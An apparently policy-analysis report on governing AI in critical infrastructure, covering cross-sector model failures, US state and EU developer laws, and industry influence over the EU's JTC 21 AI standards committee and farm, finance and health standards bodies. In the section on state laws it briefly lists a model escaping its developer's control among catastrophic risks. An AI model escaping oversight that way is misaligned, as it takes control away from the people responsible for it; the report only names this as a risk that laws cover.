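Suppose hospitals, banks and water companies all use products built on the same language model, and an update raises the rate of serious errors in its document summaries from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. A hospital that checks 1,000 summaries a month would expect one error before the update and two afterwards, a difference it couldn't distinguish from chance. If 100 organisations each checked 1,000 summaries and pooled the results, the total would rise from about 100 errors to about 200, far outside normal variation. But nobody routinely pools such results across sectors.

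It is also unclear who would act on them. US bank examiners can ask a bank about its supplier, and the OCC's AI framework covers third-party and vendor risk. The FDA can intervene if the hospital's product is a medical device. The Environmental Protection Agency oversees drinking water. Each regulator can deal with the error in its own field, but none is responsible for the model in all its uses.

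An AI agent can cross sectors in a single task. A user might ask one to reorder a medicine, pay for it and claim the cost from an insurer. If the agent orders the wrong strength, the payment and the claim may still be correct for the product ordered, so the bank and the insurer have nothing to report. The pharmacy may see only a valid order from a customer. The error came from the agent, which none of the three companies supplied.

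The US government has not settled these responsibilities. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" among the work still to do. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, would be an obvious candidate for part of the job. But Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reports that CISA is not on the White House's AI task force.

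Sector agencies have also lacked a good common method for assessing AI risks. In December 2024, GAO found that federal guidance for these assessments did not fully address both how likely AI-related attacks are and how much harm they could do, according to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. Agencies need both measures to rank risks. The Department of Homeland Security, which wrote the guidance, agreed to improve it.

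One proposal is to make AI a separate critical infrastructure sector. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), argues that AI infrastructure qualifies, partly because existing rules and institutions don't adequately manage risks across the sector. CISA would be the lead agency, as Johnson reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). The designation would give the industry access to federal services and an official place to discuss shared failures. It would not by itself give CISA the power to make a developer withdraw a faulty update.

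An organisation that uses a model often can't find the fault itself because it normally has no access to the training data or internal workings. The New Lines Institute (2026) argues that general-purpose models do not yet meet the standard for safety-critical uses. It wants performance guarantees, interpretable outputs, and a way to intervene in a model's internal mechanisms while it runs. A model can be excellent on average without offering any of these, so better test scores don't fully answer the argument. Sector profiles can tell a hospital or water company to demand these features, but a small buyer has little power to get them.

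### Laws for model developers

Rules for model developers can help because they apply before a model reaches any sector. The EU has such rules, and three US states have passed laws on the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the state laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement, the first in any US state.

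| Rules | Start | Main duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
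| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU's rules deal most directly with buyers who can't inspect the model. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a developer must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A company that makes medical software would get this information, but a hospital that buys the software would have to rely on what the company passes on.

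The state laws are mainly about catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An update that doubles errors in medical summaries would not qualify, even if it harmed patients in hundreds of hospitals. The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, to include serious effects on health or safety that come from a model's capabilities and can spread through the products built on it. The duty to assess those risks applies only to the most powerful models, though many widely used products are built on one of them.

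Proposals for a US federal law have the same emphasis as the state laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for harmonised rules focused on the most severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its main proposal is a compulsory evaluation before release by CAISI, a centre within NIST. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could proceed if it missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore be limited by CAISI's staffing. Meanwhile, technology executives signed a voluntary self-regulation framework at the White House in September 2026, according to Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*.

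These rules leave out many ordinary failures that sectors share, which are too widespread for one sector regulator and too mild for a law about catastrophes. Legislators could address much of this gap with modest duties. For example, they could require developers to announce significant updates in advance, keep the previous version available for some months, and collect error reports from customers in every sector. Hospitals and banks would then have time to test the new version before having to use it.

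### Carnegie's case for acting early

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that the US should make AI in critical infrastructure more resilient before operators come to depend on it. They draw a comparison with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They draw on established practice for introducing risky technology into critical systems, and address their remedies to federal and state governments and companies.

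Part of Pendleton and colleagues' case depends on looking across sectors. AI helps run the electricity grid, and the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure in the grid or the data centres can spread to the other. A power regulator that looked only at power companies could overlook this mutual dependence. They also expect AI to replace some workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. Both problems would be cheaper to address now than after operators have rebuilt their systems around AI.

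The timing argument is persuasive, but it does not show that a common set of practices would work. A core that applies to banks, railways and water companies may become so vague that nobody can fail it, a problem the AI RMF already has. The paper's own examples also show why sectors need different settings. A faulty model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while one at a utility might cause a power outage.

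Some common requirements can be tested if the core defines the test and each sector sets the threshold for passing. For example, a core could require every operator to show once a year that it can work without its AI for a set time. The time might be an hour for a payment system and three days for a waterworks. A power company would also have to show that it could restart the grid while the data centres were still without electricity. An inspector could check whether an operator passed and compare results across sectors. This approach would not work for accuracy, because each sector has to measure it differently.

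Others are making related proposals. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group whose members sell security products for industrial systems, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its paper *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations, including stronger basic cybersecurity and more use of AI for defence. Its members would presumably benefit from more use of AI for defence. Keith's *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (2026) covers an event where speakers called for closer cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure providers, which is useful but even harder to test than resilience.

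A drill in which operators work without AI would suit small operators better than most of the profiles do. A one-person water authority can't audit a language model, but it can switch the software off for a day and check whether the pumps still deliver clean water. The authority could pass only if that person still knew how to run the pumps by hand.

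## Who writes Europe's general AI standards, and does industry dominate?

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the EU AI Act. Companies and consultancies probably supply about half of its experts. Outsiders can't check that share, because the committee doesn't publish its membership and its internal list doesn't show who employs each expert. Industry has a clearer majority in at least three of the national committees that decide how countries vote. But in the best-documented dispute, over quality management, the largest technology companies did not get the standard they wanted.

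Membership matters more for JTC 21 than for most committees that write product standards. As Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers can settle among themselves how to test whether a toy catches fire, but JTC 21 also has to deal with questions such as how representative training data must be, and the companies that build AI may want different answers from the people it assesses.

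### From the Commission's request to a cited standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The European Commission asked them for AI standards in May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, and replaced that request in 2025 with one that fits the final text.

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Each has a "mirror committee" on AI, where the country's companies, universities and others agree on a national position. The European Commission calls this the national delegation principle. The national bodies also appoint the experts who write the drafts.

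JTC 21 has five working groups. Group 1 coordinates, and the others write standards:

- Group 2 covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- Group 3 covers data, bias and logging.
- Group 4 covers human oversight, transparency, accuracy and robustness.
- Group 5 covers cybersecurity.

Experts in a working group represent themselves and their employers, not their countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, says a draft often starts as an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on data quality, for example, can submit it. If the group builds on that policy, the company will have little to change when the standard applies.

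| Stage | Who decides | Who can shape the text | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | Stakeholder bodies that the Commission consults | The request |
| Drafting | Working group, by consensus | Experts appointed to the group | No drafts, minutes or list of members |
| Public enquiry | Working group, which answers the comments | Anyone in a member country, through the national body | The draft |
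| Formal vote | National bodies | Members of the mirror committees | Membership of a few mirror committees |
| Review and citation | Commission | Commission officials, who can refuse to cite the standard | The cited standard |

Participants have the most influence during drafting, the stage least visible to outsiders. By the time of the public enquiry, the structure is largely fixed, and commenters can mostly ask for changes to particular clauses. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a national government can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

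Drafting also takes a lot of time. In 2025 the draft on risk management received more than 1,300 comments and the one on quality management more than 1,100, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Group 2 handles both drafts, and would need 200 hours of meetings to spend five minutes on each comment. A volunteer from a small charity probably can't attend every meeting, unlike someone whose employer pays for the time.

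### Who is in the room

JTC 21 has a membership list and minutes, but only people involved in the work can read them. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives data protection and copyright as the reasons. It adds that anyone interested can register with their national body and ask to take part. That is true, but the process can be slow, and one expert from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

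That expert spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) also quotes a rule in the code of conduct against revealing other participants' identity or affiliation, but the quotation makes the rule look stricter than it is. The full sentence, which the European Commission later quoted, applies when participants use meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Still, the expert believed that the rules barred even discussing who was on the committee, so the rule may deter people from saying things it permits.

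Even for insiders, the online list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent. A Commission official at a meeting could therefore hear a German consultant and a French one support the same amendment without knowing that they share a client.

### Two counts with opposite results

The Observatory's researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom others described as participants, and a few more from sources such as conference pages. They found 143 people.

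| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The often-quoted figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other groups, and presumably includes people from public authorities and standards bodies.

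The count is incomplete. In January 2025 the Commission said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the Observatory missed 57, and companies and consultancies would make up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on how many of those 57 worked for them. The Observatory saw no reason to assume that some people are more likely than others to report their membership online. But consultants may well be overrepresented in the count, because they can attract clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants have no such incentive.

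JTC 21's own questionnaire, launched on 14 March 2025, gave the opposite result. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The committee shared the results internally in August. The Commission has not given the exact share, the number of people who answered, or what counts as an independent.

That definition could explain the whole difference. If the Observatory had classed its 24 consultants as independents, 62% of its sample would have been in the groups the Commission lists, assuming that "everyone else" belongs there too. Reclassifying just seven consultants would have turned its corporate majority into a minority. The Observatory also classified people by where they work, while the questionnaire asked them which interest they represent. Somebody who runs a one-person consultancy and advises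 a cloud company could be a consultant in the Observatory's count and truthfully answer "independent" in the questionnaire.

Different response rates could also explain it. Suppose 110 of 200 experts (55%) work for companies or consultancies. If 40% of them answer the questionnaire and 60% of the other experts do, there will be 44 answers from industry and 54 from everyone else. The other experts would then make up 55% of respondents. Such a gap in response rates is plausible, because a trade union official chairs the group that ran the questionnaire, and experts who worry about industry influence had more reason to answer it.

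The Commission has used both results. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it cited the questionnaire in response to a complaint about industry dominance. The membership may have changed between the two statements, but neither included figures to show this. The Commission also says it holds no official statistics on the subject.

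More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from US corporations, roughly as many as came from civil society. Neither count shows that a few American companies fill the committee. Some figures for individual companies depend on whether former employees count. Euronews (2025) reported at least three people from Google, while the Observatory lists one current employee and two recent former employees. At least two experts worked for DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association that later campaigned to take machinery out of the main AI Act rules.

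### Votes and working hours

The national mirror committees are better evidence of industry's weight, because they determine the votes and some publish their members. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. In the UK, whose standards body still takes part in European work, industry had over half of the 89 seats and civil society had two. In France, industry also had more than half of the seats, and civil society had 4%. These are the Observatory's counts, and committees that publish their membership may differ from those that don't.

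Large companies can join several of these committees. A national body generally accepts any company with an office in the country, so a multinational can help shape the positions of France, Germany and Ireland, while a small German firm has a say only in Germany's. One company's view can therefore look like agreement among several countries. Camille Dornier, a former consumer advocate who followed JTC 21's work, recalled experts from the same company, but different countries, defending each other's comments. Another expert, who remained anonymous, described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

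Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, according to the Observatory. Heads of delegation have to present the position their national committee agreed on, so they have no personal vote, but the post gives them a respected voice in the debate beforehand.

The Observatory also criticises two plenary meetings. The Irish standards body held one in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the other in Turin that November. The venue and sponsorship are weak evidence of influence. The Commission responds that the national standards body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin.

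Headcounts may not matter much. An anonymous official on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, the affiliations of those five matter far more than the makeup of a list of 200, and no published count covers them. This is only one person's estimate, but it is consistent with the hours that the comments alone must take.

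### The case for industry experts

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical skill and industry experience. It also argues that companies are the main users of standards, since they want the legal certainty that comes with a presumption of conformity.

Both points are right, within limits. An engineer who builds recruitment software knows how to measure whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and a committee without such engineers could easily write a test that doesn't work. But someone also has to decide whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and their employers benefit from a lenient answer. The need for expertise is a good reason to have many industry experts help design the test, but a weaker reason to let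 them decide how much unfairness it should allow.

EU law provides funding for four organisations to take part in standards work, which is meant to balance the committee. The amounts are yearly averages and cover all the organisations' standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads working group 2 |
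| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group, co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group |

SBS's post, leading working group 2, is probably the most valuable of these. The group is drafting some of the most important standards, on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and its leader judges when it has reached consensus. SBS represents small firms rather than large technology companies, but it is still a business organisation. Although its members may disagree with Microsoft about how much paperwork a company can afford, they would also have to follow the standards.

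None of the four can vote on a draft, so their influence depends on persuading the working groups. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi says that following the meetings and consolidating feedback is a full-time job, and the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process. Other non-profits get around the lack of a vote. SaferAI, for example, takes part through national delegations, according to the December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

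The Commission also says that clearly more civil society experts take part in JTC 21 than in work on other product safety laws. If so, 9% may be high for a standards committee, but it is still low for one that deals with discrimination.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of working group 2. On 16 July, it complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission replied to the request in August, saying that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The Observatory did not ask the Commission to review that answer.

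The complaint relied on *James Elliott Construction*, the judgment that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and on *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards. The Observatory concluded that the process of writing them should be open as well. It made four demands:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts.
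- Consultants should declare their interests and their clients.
- Minutes and working documents should be public.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests on the committee.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Anjinho (2025) sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect its documents. One question was how the Commission could disclaim responsibility for the standards' content when the Court had referred to its "detailed monitoring" of the work.

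The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process and check the final standards, but said that their technical content was up to CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. On access to documents, it argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to drafts and minutes. It also said that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

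The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good objection to copying the rules in full, but not to the demand to publish affiliations, since a company engineer could stay on the committee if JTC 21 only had to name the company. The commercial argument is also weaker for a list of members than for a draft. National bodies sell standards, and a free draft might reduce sales, but few people would refuse to buy a standard because they knew who wrote it.

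In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Anjinho welcomed the reply but noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked to meet by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

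The decision came on 25 November 2026, and its summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's participation. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the process more transparent, and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman's office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

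The Ombudsman's decision gives both sides some support, but it does not settle whether industry dominates JTC 21, because the inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, not the committee's membership. The Commission has a fairly easy way to follow the Ombudsman's advice. Its standardisation request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how well they have included different interests. The Commission could ask them to count experts by type of employer in those reports and publish the totals without names, which would avoid most of the data protection problem.

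### Does membership affect the text?

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI in an organisation, is the clearest test of whether industry dominates. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committee told the Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard for the European committee, JTC 21, to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. Many of them operate worldwide and would have preferred one standard everywhere. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

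The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled that it did not meet Article 17. The main reason was that risk in the AI Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while risk in the ISO standard concerns an organisation's own objectives. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects some applicants from one ethnic group. The lender expects this to cost €50,000 in complaints and lost business, and a better model would cost €200,000. Under the ISO definition, the lender could record the risk and reasonably accept it. Under the AI Act, it has to consider the harm to the applicants, which neither figure includes.

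JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, prEN 18286, and went through the international text line by line to see what it could keep. In October 2025, the draft became the first of the Commission's requested standards to reach public enquiry.

ISO/IEC 42001 will probably still become a European standard. National bodies voted 21 to none, with five abstentions, for a proposal to adopt it, and a separate enquiry on it ran until February 2026. A company could then follow a European standard on AI management and wrongly think it had met Article 17. The presumption of conformity is supposed to come from a different standard, prEN 18286.

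This episode is good evidence that large companies do not control the committee's results, but it is only one case, and the mismatch was easy to notice because the Commission could compare two published texts. If a company persuaded a working group to turn a single requirement into a recommendation, outsiders would have no earlier draft to compare with the final version.

Companies may also gain influence through international standards before JTC 21 starts work. By mid-2025, CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, listed in ETUC's June newsletter. Eight of them were adopted from the international bodies ISO and IEC. The Observatory found that six of the seven international AI standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. Civil society has less access at the international level, because the four EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to take part.

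JTC 21 has joined the international work on ISO/IEC 22440, which covers functional safety and AI. That work might eventually help with machinery problems such as a tractor whose detector misses people even though nothing is broken. ISO leads the project, so experts who work only at the European level will find it harder to influence.

In February 2025, the Commission had about a dozen officials check all the drafts against a list of criteria. For example, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. The officials found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

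Companies trying to keep their obligations light would probably favour vague requirements. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the Observatory that many participants prefer standards about good practice to enforceable requirements. But a committee with no companies might also produce vague drafts, because it would still have to cover credit scores, exam marking and medical scans in one text. NIST's framework and the farm and hospital documents have the same weakness.

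Researchers could separate these explanations if JTC 21 published the comments on each draft, along with each commenter's type of employer and the group's decision. They could check whether groups accept comments from companies more often than similar comments from civil society, and whether the accepted ones weaken requirements. Two drafts alone produced more than 2,400 comments, so there would be plenty of data.

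### The standards are late

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. In December of that year, most had not reached public enquiry, according to ETUC.

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging | International draft in enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight, with more on logging | Enquiry expected from 23 January 2026 |
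| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected from 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Risk management | Group reviewing over 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions |
| Datasets, bias | Working drafts expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Group rewriting the draft after criticism from the Commission |

The Commission had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act by the time it answered the Ombudsman in February 2026. The Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications as a replacement, but it was not planning to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

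Commission officials mostly blame the delay on a shortage of technical experts. The Observatory's sources point to the argument over ISO/IEC 42001, which delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some suspect that large companies slowed the work on purpose so that international standards would be used instead. No public evidence shows intent, and the companies had a reason to want the standards on time, because without them they have to show compliance another way.

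Late standards are hardest on small companies. A multinational can pay lawyers to interpret Article 15's "appropriate" accuracy, while a ten-person start-up would much rather follow a published test. Most of the AI developers Kilian and colleagues interviewed thought complying with one standard took about a year. The duties for systems such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, so if the Commission cites a standard after December 2026, these companies will have less time than they say they need.

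CEN and CENELEC have responded with strict time limits for dealing with comments. This should speed up the work, but it also favours organisations with enough staff to cover several meetings in the same week. A consumer group with one specialist has to choose which draft to follow.

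## Is industry influence stronger in sector bodies than in general ones?

Industry has more influence over the bodies that write AI rules for farm machinery and finance than over the general body JTC 21, where campaigners found that 9% of experts came from civil society. Manufacturers fund and staff much of the work on farm machinery standards, and financial firms developed their AI framework with regulators and consultants. Healthcare is more mixed, because hospitals that buy AI sit alongside companies that sell it. It is much less clear that industry's presence weakens the rules, and most of the useful evidence comes from older safety standards for wiring, chemicals and furniture.

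### Farm machinery

ISO 18497, the standard for driverless farm machines, comes from ISO's subcommittee on agricultural electronics (SC 19). Only national standards bodies can vote there, but other organisations can contribute as liaisons. ISO lists 15 liaisons, none of which represents farm workers. They include the European machinery makers' association CEMA, the manufacturers' foundation AEF, and Small Business Standards. Eight deal with animals, among them the international federations of kennel clubs and cat breeders, because SC 19 also writes standards for electronic animal tags.

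Workers can still take part through their national standards body. ISO states in the final draft of ISO 18497 part 1 that stakeholder groups, including trade unions, "have been given the possibility to participate". That is weak evidence that these groups did participate, and ISO does not publish the names or employers of the experts who wrote the text.

The German standards body DIN runs SC 19's secretariat, and its mechanical engineering committee, NAM, runs the German committee that follows SC 19's work. The machinery makers' association VDMA provides NAM's money, staff and organisation, according to NAM's 2024 brochure *Normenausschuss Maschinenbau*. VDMA spends more than €4 million a year on this and pays for about 40 full-time employees. The German committee is called Technical Committee Electronics, according to DIN's *ISO/TC 23/SC 19 Agricultural electronics*. VDMA's own committee,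 which leads the industry's work on sensor tests, has almost the same name. The two committees probably share many members, but this is hard to confirm without membership lists.

In its brochure, NAM openly promotes membership as a way for companies to influence standards in line with their own product development and to learn about future requirements before their competitors do. It also quotes a former German minister's remark that whoever makes the standard has the market.

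AEF works one step earlier. According to its *Powering Agricultural Electronics*, it does not write international standards itself but helps turn its guidelines into ISO standards. Seven manufacturers and two associations, VDMA and its American counterpart AEM, founded AEF in 2008. A slide by Hofmann (2012) equates the founding members with the funders and the steering committee, so the founders both paid for AEF and led it. AEF (2022) announced a new chair from CNH Industrial, who replaced one from Kubota.

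### Finance and healthcare

The Cyber Risk Institute, which developed the financial framework with 230 controls, began in May 2020 as a coalition of 31 financial institutions and trade associations. ABA Banking Journal's *New Industry Coalition to Support Banks' Cyber Risk, Compliance Efforts* (2020) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, led the coalition. One of the coalition's aims was to reduce the time banks spent on compliance. In *The CRI Coalition*, DTCC, a company that settles securities trades and has a seat on the institute's board, cites a survey in which security chiefs reported spending up to 40% of their time on requests from regulators. The complaint is reasonable, but the firms making it would benefit from shorter questionnaires.

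Regulators were more closely involved in this framework than in the farm standards. It came from a partnership between an industry council with more than 70 members and a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory organisations. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that the council's chair came from PNC, a large bank, and its vice chair from the Bank Policy Institute. KPMG lists banks, credit unions, insurers and trade associations among the participants but no consumer group. KPMG describes itself as a key contributor, and it sells services to firms that want to apply the framework.

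CHAI, the health coalition, started in 2021 with a different mix of founders, including academic hospitals such as Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic, along with Google and Microsoft. The hospitals are partly a check on the technology companies, because a hospital that buys a bad tool has to deal with the consequences. But the hospitals also have their own interests. CHAI's guidance with the Joint Commission is fairly specific about what hospitals should ask vendors, but vague about when hospitals should obtain patients' consent. That is roughly what one would expect from a body in which hospitals have much more influence than patients, though it is also hard to write a precise rule about consent.

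| Body | Founders | Funding | Leadership | Who drafts | Place for those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO SC 19 | ISO, 1990 | DIN runs the secretariat, and experts' employers usually pay for their time | Chair's employer not stated | Working group, members not public | No farm workers among liaisons; unions can join through national bodies |
| AEF | Seven manufacturers and two associations, 2008 | Core members' contributions and general members' fees | Chair from CNH Industrial, appointed 2022 | Teams of experts from member companies | No farm workers among core members |
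| VDMA, farm machinery | German machinery makers | Member companies | Executives of makers and suppliers | Its committees; the sensor group includes academics and testers | No farm workers listed in the sensor group |
| Cyber Risk Institute | 31 financial firms and associations, 2020 | Presumably members; amounts unclear | Board of security and privacy officials | More than 100 organisations contributed to the AI framework | No bank customers or consumer groups named |
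| CHAI | Academic hospitals and technology companies, 2021 | Membership fees; breakdown unclear | Chief executive and board | Working groups of members | Patient advocates can contribute; voting weight unclear |

The table does not show that AI errors harm banks more directly than they harm tractor makers. Banks lose money when a model misjudges defaults, so they have a good reason to write strict controls on accuracy, but less reason to do so on discrimination. A tractor maker may have to pay compensation after an accident, but its own staff are rarely in the field, where they could be hurt.

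### How companies gain influence

Attending meetings is expensive. SC 19's next meeting is provisionally planned for five days in South Korea in April 2027. If a union official needed €3,000 for travel and seven working days at €400 each, the trip would cost €5,800, and two such meetings a year would cost €11,600. That is about 3% of the yearly EU grant that ETUC receives for all its standards work, and it would pay for participation in only one subcommittee. A manufacturer would hardly notice the cost, and its engineer would probably learn something useful for its next product.

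Membership fees are a smaller obstacle. AEF's *Membership* lists a fee of €3,000 a year for general members, and universities and non-profit organisations can be exempt. But a union that joined for free would still need an engineer who could follow the discussion.

As on JTC 21, influence is greatest at the drafting stage. VDMA's group on sensor tests includes manufacturers, sensor suppliers, academics and professional testers, and VDMA plans to take the group's work to ISO. If the group's draft proposes only upright test dummies, somebody else has to notice that people in fields also kneel and lie down. NAM's employees do technical work on standards as well as organising meetings. This helps small companies that can't spare an engineer, but it means people on VDMA's payroll help write the text.

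Makers also hold much of the relevant knowledge. A tractor company knows how often its detector failed in its own trials, but an outsider on the committee usually does not. If the company says a miss rate of one in 100,000 is unachievable, the other members can't easily tell whether it is right or wants to avoid the cost.

A standard's scope can exclude hazards. ISO 18497 excludes public roads and forestry, and the principles in part 1 do not apply to any hazard that a risk assessment finds is not significant. The maker normally carries out that assessment, so a company that underestimates how often people enter a field also reduces what it must do to meet the standard. The financial industry helped to set the requirements in its own framework, under which a firm at the lowest stage of AI adoption has to consider only 21 of the 230 controls.

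Many of the texts are behind a paywall. ISO charges 100 Swiss francs for part 1 of ISO 18497, which relies on the other three parts and on ten standards outside the series. If all 14 cost the same, a farm workers' group would have to pay 1,400 francs to read the full requirements. This is trivial for a manufacturer, but it discourages people who only want to check whether a standard protects them. The financial framework is free to download, so a body dominated by industry can still publish its work openly.

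### Are narrow committees easier to capture?

The usual argument is that a narrow committee attracts few outsiders, so a handful of companies can control it. A case from American boiler standards fits this well. In 1971, an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device was also vice-chair of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code. The executive helped draft a question to the subcommittee, and its chair wrote a reply suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, which the leading maker's sales staff then used against the competitor. Two people were thus able to misuse the society's authority without changing the standard. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law.

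Opening a decision to more people does not always prevent capture, as a dispute over electrical wiring shows. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the main American electrical code. An expert panel approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, in more buildings. Steel conduit makers, led by the largest, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its 1980 annual meeting. It failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court described these events in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), in which it refused to exempt the steel makers from competition law. The narrow panel had resisted the largest firms, but the much larger meeting did not. (The result doesn't settle whether plastic conduit was safe, because the steel makers also raised concerns about toxic fumes.)

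The opposite argument is that narrow committees are harder for industry to capture because their members understand the hazards, may be liable for accidents, and answer to an expert regulator. Expertise clearly helped the NFPA panel, but it protects less against industry influence when it comes from the companies whose products the committee is judging.

Exposure limits for workplace chemicals are an example of industry influence in a sector body. For decades, a committee of American industrial hygienists has published recommended limits, which many governments have copied into law. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting limits for 104 substances. For 15 of those, the committee's documentation relied only on these communications. Company employees who served as consultants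 had primary responsibility for some chemicals made by their own employers. They had influence, whatever their formal status, because they supplied the information and did the work.

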